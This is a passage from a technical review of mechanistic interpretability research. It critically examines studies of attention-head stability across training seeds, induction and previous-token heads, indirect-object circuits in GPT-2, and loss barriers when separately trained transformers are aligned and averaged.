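Some early heads do seem unspecialised. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) aimed to reduce the computation needed for training by replacing some attention maps with fixed ones. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with 12 layers of 12 heads and measured how much each head's map varied from one text to another. In each of three seeds, between 21 and 24 of the 36 heads that varied least were in the first four layers, compared with the 12 expected from an even spread.

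Nearly half of the heads in the first third of the model had maps that depended relatively little on the text, compared with about one in seven in the rest. These heads also spread their attention widely, giving only 19 per cent of it to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41 per cent for other heads at similar depths. When Li and colleagues froze the maps of all 36 heads halfway through training, the finished model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was only 0.8 per cent higher.

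Heads with broad attention that hardly depends on the words will look similar in any run, and their high cosine similarity will be counted as stability. This probably explains a good part of the high scores in early layers, though how much is uncertain. The texts in that study were 4,096 tokens long, far longer than the prompts in the stability study, and its measure of variation favours diffuse heads.

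The same explanation does not work for the late layers, because the low-variation heads were not concentrated there. Attention sinks, which raise the cosine between any two heads that share them, might explain some of the recovery. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found sinks even in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, so the models in the stability study are large enough to have them. But sinks are also common in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, where they would raise the scores too. Removing the first token from the comparison could therefore deepen the dip as well as flatten the rise after it.

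The finding that middle-layer heads are the most distinctive relies on the same cosine similarity, so it doesn't resolve the question. If attention is sharper in the middle layers, heads there will score lower both with neighbouring heads and with heads in other runs, so "least stable" and "most distinctive" may be largely the same observation.

The within-layer baseline suggested earlier would be more informative. Suppose heads in an early layer score 0.98 against their matches in other runs and 0.97 against other heads in the same layer, while heads in a middle layer score 0.70 and 0.35. The early layer is more stable by the published measure, but only a match in the middle layer would do much to identify a specific head.

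### Depth, prompt length and query weights

Bali and colleagues find that the gap between a model's most and least stable layers is wider in deeper models. In the 8-layer example above, it is about 0.30. Some widening is expected because deeper models have more layers. If stability varied randomly among layers, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations for two layers, 2.1 for four, 2.8 for eight and 3.3 for twelve. The position of the least stable layer is better evidence that stability depends on depth within the model, because random variation would not repeatedly put that layer near the middle.

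The gap is also slightly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8. Choosing the best match from 16 candidates instead of 8 raises the best score even when the heads are unrelated, and low scores have the most room to rise. This could explain the smaller gap without the heads being any more alike.

Stability fell steeply on longer prompts, especially in the middle layers. The team attributes this to tokens having more ways to interact in longer prompts, but part of the fall may come from cosine similarity itself, as the earlier calculations for simple heads showed. Sinks may also contribute, since Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads met their definition of a sink on longer texts.

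But two heads that do the same thing would score 1 at every prompt length. The steep fall in the middle layers therefore suggests that many of the matches there were never close and only looked close on short prompts. If so, the scores from longer prompts are more reliable, though even 50 words is a small part of the 1,024 tokens these models can process at once.

Layers with larger query weights tend to be less stable. For each configuration, Bali and colleagues correlated the average size of a layer's query matrices with its stability:

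| Layers | Configurations | Correlation across layers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −1 in seven, +1 in one | – |
| 4 | 8 | −0.96 to −0.22 | −0.87 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.84 to −0.03 | −0.68 |
| 12 | 2 | −0.82 and −0.51 | – |

The first row is uninformative, because a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1. Only four of the other 18 correlations would be significant at the 5 per cent level, but all 18 are negative, so the pattern is probably real.

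The meaning of this result is less clear because a smaller $W_K$ can offset a larger $W_Q$, so the size of the QK product would be a better measure. If larger query weights do go with a larger product, they make attention sharper, which lowers the cosine between unlike heads. This could explain the result without instability during training, which the team mentions as a possible link.

### Adam and AdamW

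The most practical result concerns weight decay. AdamW modifies Adam, a widely used optimiser, by also shrinking every weight slightly at each step. AdamW with no decay is the same as Adam, so the comparison is between no decay and a decay setting of 0.1.

With AdamW, stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, but only slightly in the 2- and 4-layer models that had them. The gap between the most and least stable layers narrowed, though the least stable layer stayed at about the same depth. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed. Bali and colleagues conclude that anyone training a model can make its heads more reproducible with almost no loss in performance.

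The small models used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.0001 with both optimisers. For GPT-2 Small, however, the published settings give 0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW. The AdamW runs therefore had both weight decay and twice the learning rate, and either change could explain the improvement. The 8-layer models are stronger evidence because they had equal learning rates and 50 seeds per optimiser.

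The improvement has at least three possible explanations. One is that weight decay really pushes different runs towards the same solution, as a penalty on large weights does in the linear networks discussed earlier.

Another possible explanation is that weight decay makes attention less sharp. If the query and key weights each shrink by 10 per cent, the scores shrink by 19 per cent. Starting from $\sigma=1$, the cosine between two unrelated heads would then rise from 0.37 to 0.52, even though the heads had no more in common. As a check on how AdamW works, the team showed that weight decay reduced the size of the heads' outputs. This confirms that weight decay works as expected, but we can't tell from it whether the heads really agree more or their attention is just less sharp.

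The third possibility is sinks. Gu and colleagues trained a model of about 60 million parameters (without embeddings) with different amounts of weight decay, and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average:

| Weight decay | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
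| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |

At a weight decay of 0.1, the setting used in the stability study, the increase is only three percentage points, but the same setting can have a very different effect in another training run. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the weight decay times the learning rate, so the total shrinkage depends on the number of steps.

The small models in the stability study trained on batches of five sequences. If each sequence had the full 1,024 tokens, two billion tokens would take about 390,000 steps, and weight decay alone would shrink a weight to about 2 per cent of its starting value. Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with a learning rate that started at 0.0004 and then declined, so a weight decay of 0.1 would leave roughly two thirds of the starting value. Matching the stability study's total shrinkage would take a weight decay of around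 1.0, and at that level they found sinks more than twice as common as with no decay.

This is only a rough comparison between different architectures. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, settings that high also made predictions noticeably worse, whereas AdamW left perplexity almost unchanged in the stability study. Sinks are still a serious candidate explanation. They could also contribute to the improvement in GPT-2 Small through the learning rate, since smaller learning rates produced fewer sinks.

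Separating the three explanations would take little extra work, because the code and the weights of all the models are public and no new training is needed. If weight decay makes runs more similar, it should raise the similarity of matched heads more than unmatched ones, and the effect should remain after the first token is deleted from the maps.

### Do the unstable heads matter more?

Bali and colleagues tested whether the heads that vary between seeds affect the model's performance, because interpretability researchers could ignore them if they did little. They set the output of each head in the anchor model to zero, one head at a time, and recorded how much perplexity rose on the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they then correlated this rise with the heads' stability.

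The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative in later layers, meaning that the less stable heads there tended to be more important. The abstract, which is the same in the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, states without qualification that unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than their peers. A summary for general readers on the conference's website limits the claim to "some deeper layers".

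The more careful wording fits the data better. In a layer with 8 heads, the correlation between two unrelated quantities typically falls between −0.4 and 0.4, so only a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 would stand out. The estimates of damage are also imprecise because the prompts contain only a few thousand tokens in total. A single layer is therefore weak evidence, though a consistent trend across many layers and configurations can still be meaningful.

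Even if the trend is real, attention sinks could produce it. Heads with strong sinks usually produce little output and match one another almost perfectly, so they look stable and switching them off does little harm. A layer with a few such heads and several active ones would show the reported pattern, and the finding would mean only that active heads matter more than inactive ones. Repeating the analysis without the first token's column, or only among heads with weak sinks, would show whether any of the trend remains.

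Measuring a head's importance by setting its output to zero also has a known drawback. This removes the part of the output that is the same for every text as well as the part that depends on the current text. Later layers may rely on the constant part, so a head can appear important even if its attention pattern carries little information. Replacing the output with its average over many texts would keep the constant part.

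### The residual stream on a different scale

Bali and colleagues suggest that models with different heads may predict text about equally well because the heads' contributions add up to much the same residual stream. To test this, they compared the stream after each attention layer between the anchor and another run, and found it consistently more stable than the heads that feed into it. The choice of optimiser made no major difference to the stream's stability.

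The stability scores for heads and for the residual stream are not on the same scale. The head score is the cosine similarity between attention maps, maximised over the candidate heads in a layer. The residual stream score is CKA with an RBF kernel, computed on activations without searching for a match. A CKA of 0.9 for the stream and a cosine of 0.7 for the heads therefore don't show that the stream is more stable.

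There are also reasons to expect a high CKA here whatever the models have learned. With one row per prompt, there would be only 100 inputs. By the approximation for linear CKA given earlier, two unrelated representations that each used 50 directions would then score about 0.33, and the RBF kernel has its own chance level. Shared inputs and a few high-variance directions can also raise the score, as described earlier. These problems would inflate CKA, whereas Bali and colleagues warn that it can underestimate similarity because it registers some differences that the next layer could undo.

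A fairer test would use CKA to measure how well runs agree on both what single heads write to the stream and the stream itself, using the same tokens and the same correction for chance. Another test would sum the outputs of a layer's heads before comparing runs. If the sums agree much better than the best-matched single heads do, the runs have divided similar work among their heads in different ways. The idea is plausible and the experiment does not contradict it, but the experiment can't show that the stream is more stable than the heads.

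## Heads with a known job: do they reappear in every seed?

Head stability measures how well heads match one another, whatever they do. Researchers can also compare seeds by defining a job and scoring every head in every model on it. They then check whether each model has a head that does the job, how deep in the network that head sits, and when in training it appeared. This doesn't require matching heads across models, because every head is scored against the same definition.

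### Two heads that continue a pattern

A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it there and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads are responsible for much of a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt.

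The two kinds of head work together. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use the sequence A 0 B 1 A, which a model should continue with 0:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from 0 to the A before it, and adds a vector to the residual stream of 0 that marks it as following A. In the same way, it marks 1 as following B.
2. In the second layer, the induction head turns the final A into a query that matches the key of any token marked as following A. Its attention goes to 0.
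3. The induction head copies the identity of that token into the stream of the final A, and the model predicts 0.

The induction head depends on the mark left in step 1, so it has to sit in a later layer than the previous-token head.

A simple score for previous-token heads is the average attention that the tokens of a sentence give to their predecessors:

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1).$$

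A head that attends evenly to every available token still scores above zero on this measure, at about 0.32 on a sentence of 5 tokens and 0.14 on one of 20. For induction heads, Singh and colleagues take the attention from the final A to the correct label (0) and subtract the attention from that A to the wrong label (1). A head that attends evenly then scores zero, so the measure needs no further baseline.

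### The same time but not the same place

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott looked for previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Trott ran 16 snapshots of each model on sentences from ten English stories and tracked the highest score any head reached.

In every seed, this score rose sharply around 1,000 training steps, when the model had seen about 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes.

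A correlation of 0.99 means the seeds agree closely on when their curves rise. If one idealised curve was low for 11 snapshots and high for the last five, and a second rose one snapshot later, the two would correlate at only 0.86. Real curves rise more gradually, so a delay would lower the correlation less. However, correlation ignores height, so a seed whose best head levels off at 0.4 could correlate perfectly with one whose best head reaches 0.9.

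The shared timing may also come from the shared training recipe. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula that predicts when induction heads appear from the batch size and the length of the training texts. For six combinations of these two settings, each repeated with three seeds, the timing varied very little between seeds. All Pythia seeds of one size share these settings, so we should expect them to reach the same milestones together even if they differ in other ways.

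Heads with different jobs appear at different points in training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that in seven Pythia models, induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, appear later, at about step 16,000.

Where these heads form is much less regular than when they form. In the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers of four heads each, the strongest previous-token heads form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, Trott found little consistency in depth beyond a weak peak in the middle layers. This fits weak universality better than strong universality.

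Trott also reports that previous-token attention develops slightly earlier and peaks higher in larger models. Some of this could come from taking the highest score among more heads (384 in the 410-million-parameter model, 24 in the 14-million-parameter one).

These results cover only one head per model, and the larger model has 383 others. Bali and colleagues object that studying heads in isolation amounts to cherry-picking, because nobody has established that those heads are representative. The objection applies to previous-token heads, which Trott chose because they are simple and useful enough for almost any language model to learn. Their regularity is no reason to expect the same of the middle-layer heads that are hardest to match between seeds.

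### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott's broader argument is that "the same head" can mean several things. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare cells between animals, and they use several criteria, such as gene expression, function and connections. Trott proposes five for the parts of language models, which we can apply to the previous-token heads:

| Axis | Two heads correspond if they | Evidence from the Pythia seeds |
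|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | same attention pattern; effect on predictions untested |
| Developmental | appear at the same point in training | strong |
| Positional | sit at the same absolute or relative depth | weak |
| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | untested |
| Configurational | occupy the same region of weight or activation space | untested |

For Trott, only the functional axis is strictly necessary, and agreement on the others adds confidence that two heads are really alike.

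The configurational axis is the hardest to test because each model has its own coordinates for the residual stream. Singh and colleagues showed that these coordinates matter by training a new second layer on top of each of three trained first layers, taken from small networks with working previous-token heads. The new second layer always started from the same random weights, which were the initial second-layer weights of one of the three networks. It learned much faster on that network's first layer than on the other two. The previous-token heads did the same job in all three networks, but apparently wrote their results in different directions, and the second layer's starting weights suited only one set of directions.

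### A head that fits two definitions

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied a job that seems less mechanical, working out the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They scored each head by how much the noun attended to the adjective. To measure how well a model separated the meanings, they tested whether the distances between its vectors for the noun in different sentences predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

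A repeat of the analysis on nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, using all 154 snapshots, showed that the models' ability to separate meanings improved at similar points in every seed. Attention to the adjective changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

Previous-token heads in the same model emerge at almost the same time and in the same two layers, so the two studies probably found many of the same heads. In the test sentences, the adjective always comes immediately before the noun, so any previous-token head will look like a disambiguation head. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main 14-million-parameter model by inserting extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of their two candidate heads then attended mainly to "of", while the other still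 attended to the adjective. The comparison of seeds used the original sentences, where the two kinds of head look alike.

To test whether the candidate heads matter, they also set the heads' query and key weights to zero in the main 14-million-parameter model. Its score on the disambiguation task fell, and the drop exceeded that from disabling other heads in the same layer by about a fifth of the intact model's score. In the 410-million-parameter model, disabling six candidates had an effect about 30 times smaller, perhaps because other heads do overlapping work. The evidence for the nine seeds comes only from attention patterns.

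### When removing a head changes almost nothing

Singh and colleagues examined the link between attention and function in networks with two attention layers of eight heads each. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give the repeated character's label, so the answer to A 0 B 1 A was 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help.

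In the main network, every second-layer head developed some induction-like attention, and the heads were backups for one another. The network still got 98 per cent right when the strongest head was the only one active in its layer. It did about as well with only the other seven, losing just a point or two of accuracy compared with the full layer. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. Three previous-token heads in the first layer were similarly redundant, and some of them served several induction heads.

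A group of heads can therefore share a job, and how they divide it may differ between seeds. Checking only whether each seed has an induction head would miss this difference.

Singh and colleagues repeated the analysis with five sets of starting weights. Across the 40 second-layer heads, those with higher induction scores also solved more of the task on their own. Attention predicted function well but not completely. When the researchers gave single heads perfect attention, most improved, but one still reached only 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two labels. That head attended to the right token but often failed to copy it correctly.

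A low induction score can also be misleading. When there were only two possible labels, some networks learned to attend to the wrong label and subtract it from the prediction. A search for heads with high induction scores would miss such a head even if it solved the task.

Induction heads appeared with every seed, as expected from a task that almost forces a network to match and copy. When Singh and colleagues trained the main network with just one active second-layer head, each of the eight could learn the task, but at different speeds. The fastest was also the one that became strongest when all eight trained together. This suggests that the heads compete and any of them could win, but the starting weights give some an advantage, which would explain why the same job ends up in different heads. Across the five seeds, however, a head's accuracy predicted its final strength better than its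 learning speed did.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measures how each head in a small language model responds to small changes in the data. Here too, the responses of second-layer heads to induction patterns followed similar curves in all four seeds.

### Indirect objects in five GPT-2 seeds

Heads also combine into larger circuits, and a standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small does this. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises two of the circuit's main parts: name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated one.

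He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested how far the circuit recurs in the five GPT-2 Small models from Stanford's Mistral project. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and so have different right answers. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. If swapping a set of heads nearly always succeeds, those heads carry the information that decides the answer.

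They tried all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs of heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. No single head succeeded even half the time, but in each seed exactly one pair of heads succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. In the table, "8.4" means head 4 of layer 8, counting from zero.

| Seed | Task accuracy | Best single head | The one sufficient pair | Success of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 8.4 and 10.10 | 96.3% |
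| 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 8.0 and 10.7 | 90.7% |
| 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 8.7 and 10.5 | 97.5% |
| 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 8.6 and 10.0 | 90.5% |
| 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 8.7 and 9.0 | 95.6% |

The head numbers vary, as expected if they are only storage slots, but the layers are consistent. Every pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. If the pairs were random, the chance that all five pairs would each have exactly one head in the same layer would be about one in a thousand. The real chance is higher, because heads that affect the answer at the last token are likely to sit late in the network. Still, position is much more regular here than for previous-token heads in Pythia.

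He and colleagues instead stress that equally accurate models have circuits of different sizes. For these five seeds, whether the sizes differ depends on the cut-off. At 90 per cent, all five need two heads, but at 95 per cent, seeds 49 and 343 need three. In the second half of seed 21's training, its best pair fell from 95.8 to 93.7 per cent and later recovered to 96.3, while task accuracy hardly changed. A difference of one head can therefore reflect a few percentage points rather than a different mechanism.

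OpenAI's GPT-2 Small is more clearly different. It needs three heads even at 90 per cent, all of them S-inhibition heads in the published circuit, and its best pair succeeds only 47 per cent of the time. But it differs from the Mistral models in more than its seed, since they were trained on a recreation of its training data and scale their attention scores differently.

The experiment swaps outputs only at the last token, so it covers the end of the circuit and leaves out heads that work on earlier tokens. Each pair is sufficient to carry the answer, but pairs in different seeds may do so differently, for example in how the two heads divide the work.

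### Differences that come from the search

Trying every pair is feasible only for small sets of heads. For larger circuits, researchers rely on automatic searches, which can find different circuits even in the same model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports repeated runs of ACDC, a widely used method that works backwards through a model and discards connections that seem unimportant. The circuits differed substantially when only the order in which ACDC visited the heads of each layer changed.

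Two copies of a network that differ only in the order of their heads could therefore appear to have different circuits. Before attributing a difference between two seeds' circuits to training, researchers should run the search several times on each model and check that the circuits differ more between models than between runs.

Models may also share structure that a list of heads does not reveal. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares small sets of directions in the activations that carry the answer to the indirect-object task in six models (three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5). After everything explained by the task and the sentence template was removed, the strongest correlation between a pair of models averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. The models' activations therefore share something beyond the right answer,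 even though the models differ in far more than their seeds. Different heads in each model could still produce this shared structure.

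## Aligning and averaging the weights of separately trained transformers

Circuit studies examine a few heads at a time, but one experiment compares all of two models' weights at once by aligning and averaging them. If the models differed only by function-preserving symmetries, undoing the symmetries would make their weights identical, and averaging them would give the same model again. If the average performs badly after alignment, either the models differ in some other way or the search for an alignment missed the right one.

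### The loss barrier

Without alignment, averaging can damage even two copies of the same network. Take a head with queries and keys of width 2, and a copy in which both have turned by an angle $\varphi$. The two heads give identical scores. But averaging their query weights and their key weights separately gives

$$\tfrac14W_Q(I+M)(I+M^{\top})W_K^{\top}=\frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}\,W_QW_K^{\top}.$$

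In the earlier example, averaging with the quarter-turned copy lowers the score from 6 to 3. With a half turn, the weights cancel, so every score is zero and the averaged head attends evenly to all tokens. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with scaling. If the copy's queries are ten times as large and its keys a tenth as large, averaging triples the scores.

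The usual test statistic is the loss barrier. One moves in a straight line from the weights $\theta_A$ to the weights $\theta_B$ and records the worst loss on the way:

$$B=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

Two models with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected. Some papers subtract a weighted average of the two losses, which makes little difference when the losses are similar. A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, so a barrier of $B$ means perplexity rises by a factor of $e^B$ at the worst point. A barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity by about 20 per cent, and one of 6.28 multiplies it by more than 500.

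### The alignment procedure

Li and Shen align two transformers in five steps, building on the method of Theus and colleagues:

1. Fold in the normalisation layers and rotate one residual stream onto the other with $G$, as described earlier, adding a single scale factor.
2. Pair the heads of each layer one to one by the distance $C_{ij}$.
3. Pair the hidden units of each feed-forward layer by their incoming and outgoing weights.
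4. Within each pair of heads, choose the matrices $M$ and $N$ that bring the query, key, value and output weights closest together. If $M$ and $N$ are rotations, Zhang and colleagues have a formula for the best choice.
5. Pick a random $\lambda$, build the averaged model, and measure its loss on a batch of data. Adjust $G$, $M$ and $N$ by gradient descent to reduce that loss, and repeat.

The first four steps are called weight matching and need no data. The rotation and the pairings depend on one another, so one can repeat the steps. In small image models, Theus and colleagues found that the barrier stopped falling after about five rounds. The fifth step turns the procedure into learned matching. It never changes what either original model computes, because it can choose only symmetries.

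Theus and colleagues transform only one of the models, while Li and Shen transform both, a method they call dual learned matching. Li and Shen prove that any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one model, so transforming both adds no freedom. Yet dual learned matching reduced the barrier for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model from 0.27 to 0.18. The improvement can only come from an easier search, so a published barrier is an upper limit that a better search might lower.

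### Small models that differ only in their seeds

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) aligned each of the ten possible pairs of five MultiBERTs models. They based the alignment on activations instead of weights and allowed only reorderings. For every possible pair of heads, they found the ordering of the 64 value units that gave the highest total correlation, then used these totals to decide which heads to match.

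With the feed-forward layers already aligned, averaging the attention layers without aligning them gave a barrier of 4.31. Reordering units within heads while keeping the heads in their original order lowered the barrier to 4.13. Pairing the heads as well lowered it to 3.71, which still means a roughly fortyfold increase in perplexity.

When Verma and Elbayad reordered only the coordinates of the residual stream, the barrier rose from 4.95 to at least 7.34. All layers share this stream, so a single reordering has to work for every layer.

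Theus and colleagues allowed rotations of the stream and got much better results. They trained small vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, with four seeds on each of two image collections. They also trained two GPT-2-style models, each with six layers of eight heads, on a collection of books.

| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
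| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

In these models, weight matching alone removes most of the barrier without using any data. This is good evidence that the weights of separately trained models share some structure, because the method cannot fit the loss.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied learned matching to GPT-2-style models of about 30 million parameters, using five datasets and five seeds. With AdamW, the average barrier ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 across datasets, so the GPT-2 result is not specific to one pair of models. Allowing one bend in the path reduced the barrier to about 0.05. However, the bend is a complete set of trained weights, so the low barrier on the bent path is much weaker evidence of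 whether the two original models match.

### Models with up to seven billion parameters

Li and Shen used publicly available models instead of training their own. The table gives their barriers for ImageNet images (1,000 classes) and Wikipedia text.

| Model | No alignment | Weight matching | Earlier learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
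| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

These pairs differ in more than their seeds. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version without duplicates. In each of the Small and Base ViT pairs, one model was also trained on a much larger image collection. The PolyPythias models would allow a cleaner test.

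The image models still lose considerable accuracy in the middle of the path. The two ViT-Large models classify 85.8 and 83.0 per cent of images correctly, while the worst model between them classifies 69.4 per cent correctly. For ViT-Base, the two models reach 84.6 and 79.1 per cent, and the worst model between them reaches 63.8 per cent. Without alignment, accuracy in the middle falls to about 0.1 per cent, which is chance level.

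Li and Shen also left out the transformations inside heads to see how much they contribute:

| Transformations used | ViT-Base | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Without $M$ (queries and keys) | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Without $N$ (values and outputs) | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Without either | 1.48 | 0.37 |

Aligning values and outputs affects the barrier in both models, but aligning queries and keys has no effect on it in Pythia. This may be because Pythia uses rotary position encoding for part of each query and key, which limits the choice of $M$. The lack of effect doesn't mean that the two Pythia models' heads attend to the same tokens.

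Large models can still have a high barrier. It was 0.18 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models but 1.53 for two models of about 7 billion parameters from OLMo, another open family. Li and Shen suggest that the higher barrier comes from differences in training data, starting weights or the course of training. Different data can't be the whole explanation, because two 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on entirely different text collections had a barrier of only 0.55. The search for an alignment may also have been less successful for OLMo, where Li and Shen ran it for the same number of steps but at a lower learning rate.

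### How much the tuning contributes

In these larger models, weight matching alone barely lowers the barrier, and for two of the Pythia sizes it raises it. Nearly all the improvement comes from training the transformations to reduce the loss along the path.

Weight matching still finds part of the alignment. Theus and colleagues compared the rotation of the residual stream before and after tuning, and found that most of the angles added by tuning were below 45 degrees. Tuning that started from weight matching removed the barrier within two passes through the data, while tuning without it left a barrier even after 15. A roughly correct alignment can still give a terrible average. By the formula above, a leftover rotation of 45 degrees inside a head cuts its scores by 15 per cent, and such errors build up from layer to layer.

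The pairing of heads hardly changed during tuning in the small models, and Li and Shen report that no pair changed in their models when they allowed the pairing to change. But the pairing might have stayed the same even if weight matching had not found each head's true counterpart, because gradient descent is poor at swapping whole heads. A better test would be to shuffle the head pairs, tune everything else as before, and measure how much higher the barrier ends up. Starting without weight matching would not isolate the effect of head pairing, because it also removes the initial rotation and the pairing of feed-forward units.

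Tuning also adjusts many free parameters. Pythia-160M has about 295,000 in the rotation of the stream and another 590,000 in the $N$ matrices of its 144 heads. Li and Shen tuned these on about 410 million tokens from the training part of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on its test part. The tuning therefore can't have memorised the test text, but it can adapt the averaged models to Wikipedia. It can't adapt the two original models, because symmetries leave their outputs unchanged.

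The perplexities along the path suggest that this happened:

| Share of second model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.3 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| 10% | 45.4 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 73.3 | 15.7 | 51.8 |
| 90% | 47.8 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 100% | 64.7 | 13.0 | 11.6 |

At the midpoint of the path between the two original models, the merged Pythia-160M is only slightly worse than the weaker of the two. Perplexity is highest, at 82.5, 40 per cent of the way along. But mixing in a tenth of the other model lowers perplexity by about a third, which is hard to explain by the two models' similarity alone.

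Small gains near the ends of a path can occur without any tuning. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found such gains in image networks aligned by weight matching. At the largest of three widths, mixing in about a tenth of the other network's weights raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, so the effect depends on the other trained network. Accuracy and perplexity are not directly comparable, but a fall of a third in perplexity looks far too large to come from this effect alone.

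If we instead measure from the models at 10 and 90 per cent, which also benefited from the tuning, the barrier is 0.57 for Pythia-160M, about three times the published value, and 0.48 for Pythia-6.9B. Tuning on a different text collection and then measuring on WikiText would be a fairer test.

Other tasks also show a larger loss than the barrier suggests. Li and Shen tested Pythia-410M on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

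| Questions | Original model | Plain average | Aligned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 66.4% | 55.4% | 55.7% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 81.5% | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.9% | 29.7% | 35.7% |

On WikiText, alignment removed 93 per cent of the barrier for this model. On the question-answering benchmarks, it recovered 57 per cent of the accuracy lost by plain averaging for SciQ, 27 per cent for ARC-Easy and 3 per cent for PIQA. Li and Shen attribute the shortfall to limited tuning and to the lack of training on such tasks. They may be right, but if the two models differed only by symmetries, the correct alignment would preserve every ability.

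### Good averages without matching heads

Li and Shen conclude that separately trained models converge on functionally similar solutions, and that their weights converge too. A low loss barrier between two models supports a weaker claim, because averaging their weights can work even when their parts don't match.

Suppose a layer has two heads that both attend to the previous token. In model A, one head passes on which word it was and the other passes on its position. In model B, each head passes on both at half strength. No head in A has an exact counterpart in B. But if we average the models' OV products, the two averaged heads together still pass on the word and the position at full strength, so the layer's output is unchanged and the barrier is zero.

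Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, study a more extreme case, in which two unrelated computations run side by side in one network. This works if each model's weights ignore the other model's activations:

$$W^A_{\ell+1}a^B_\ell=0,\qquad W^B_{\ell+1}a^A_\ell=0.$$

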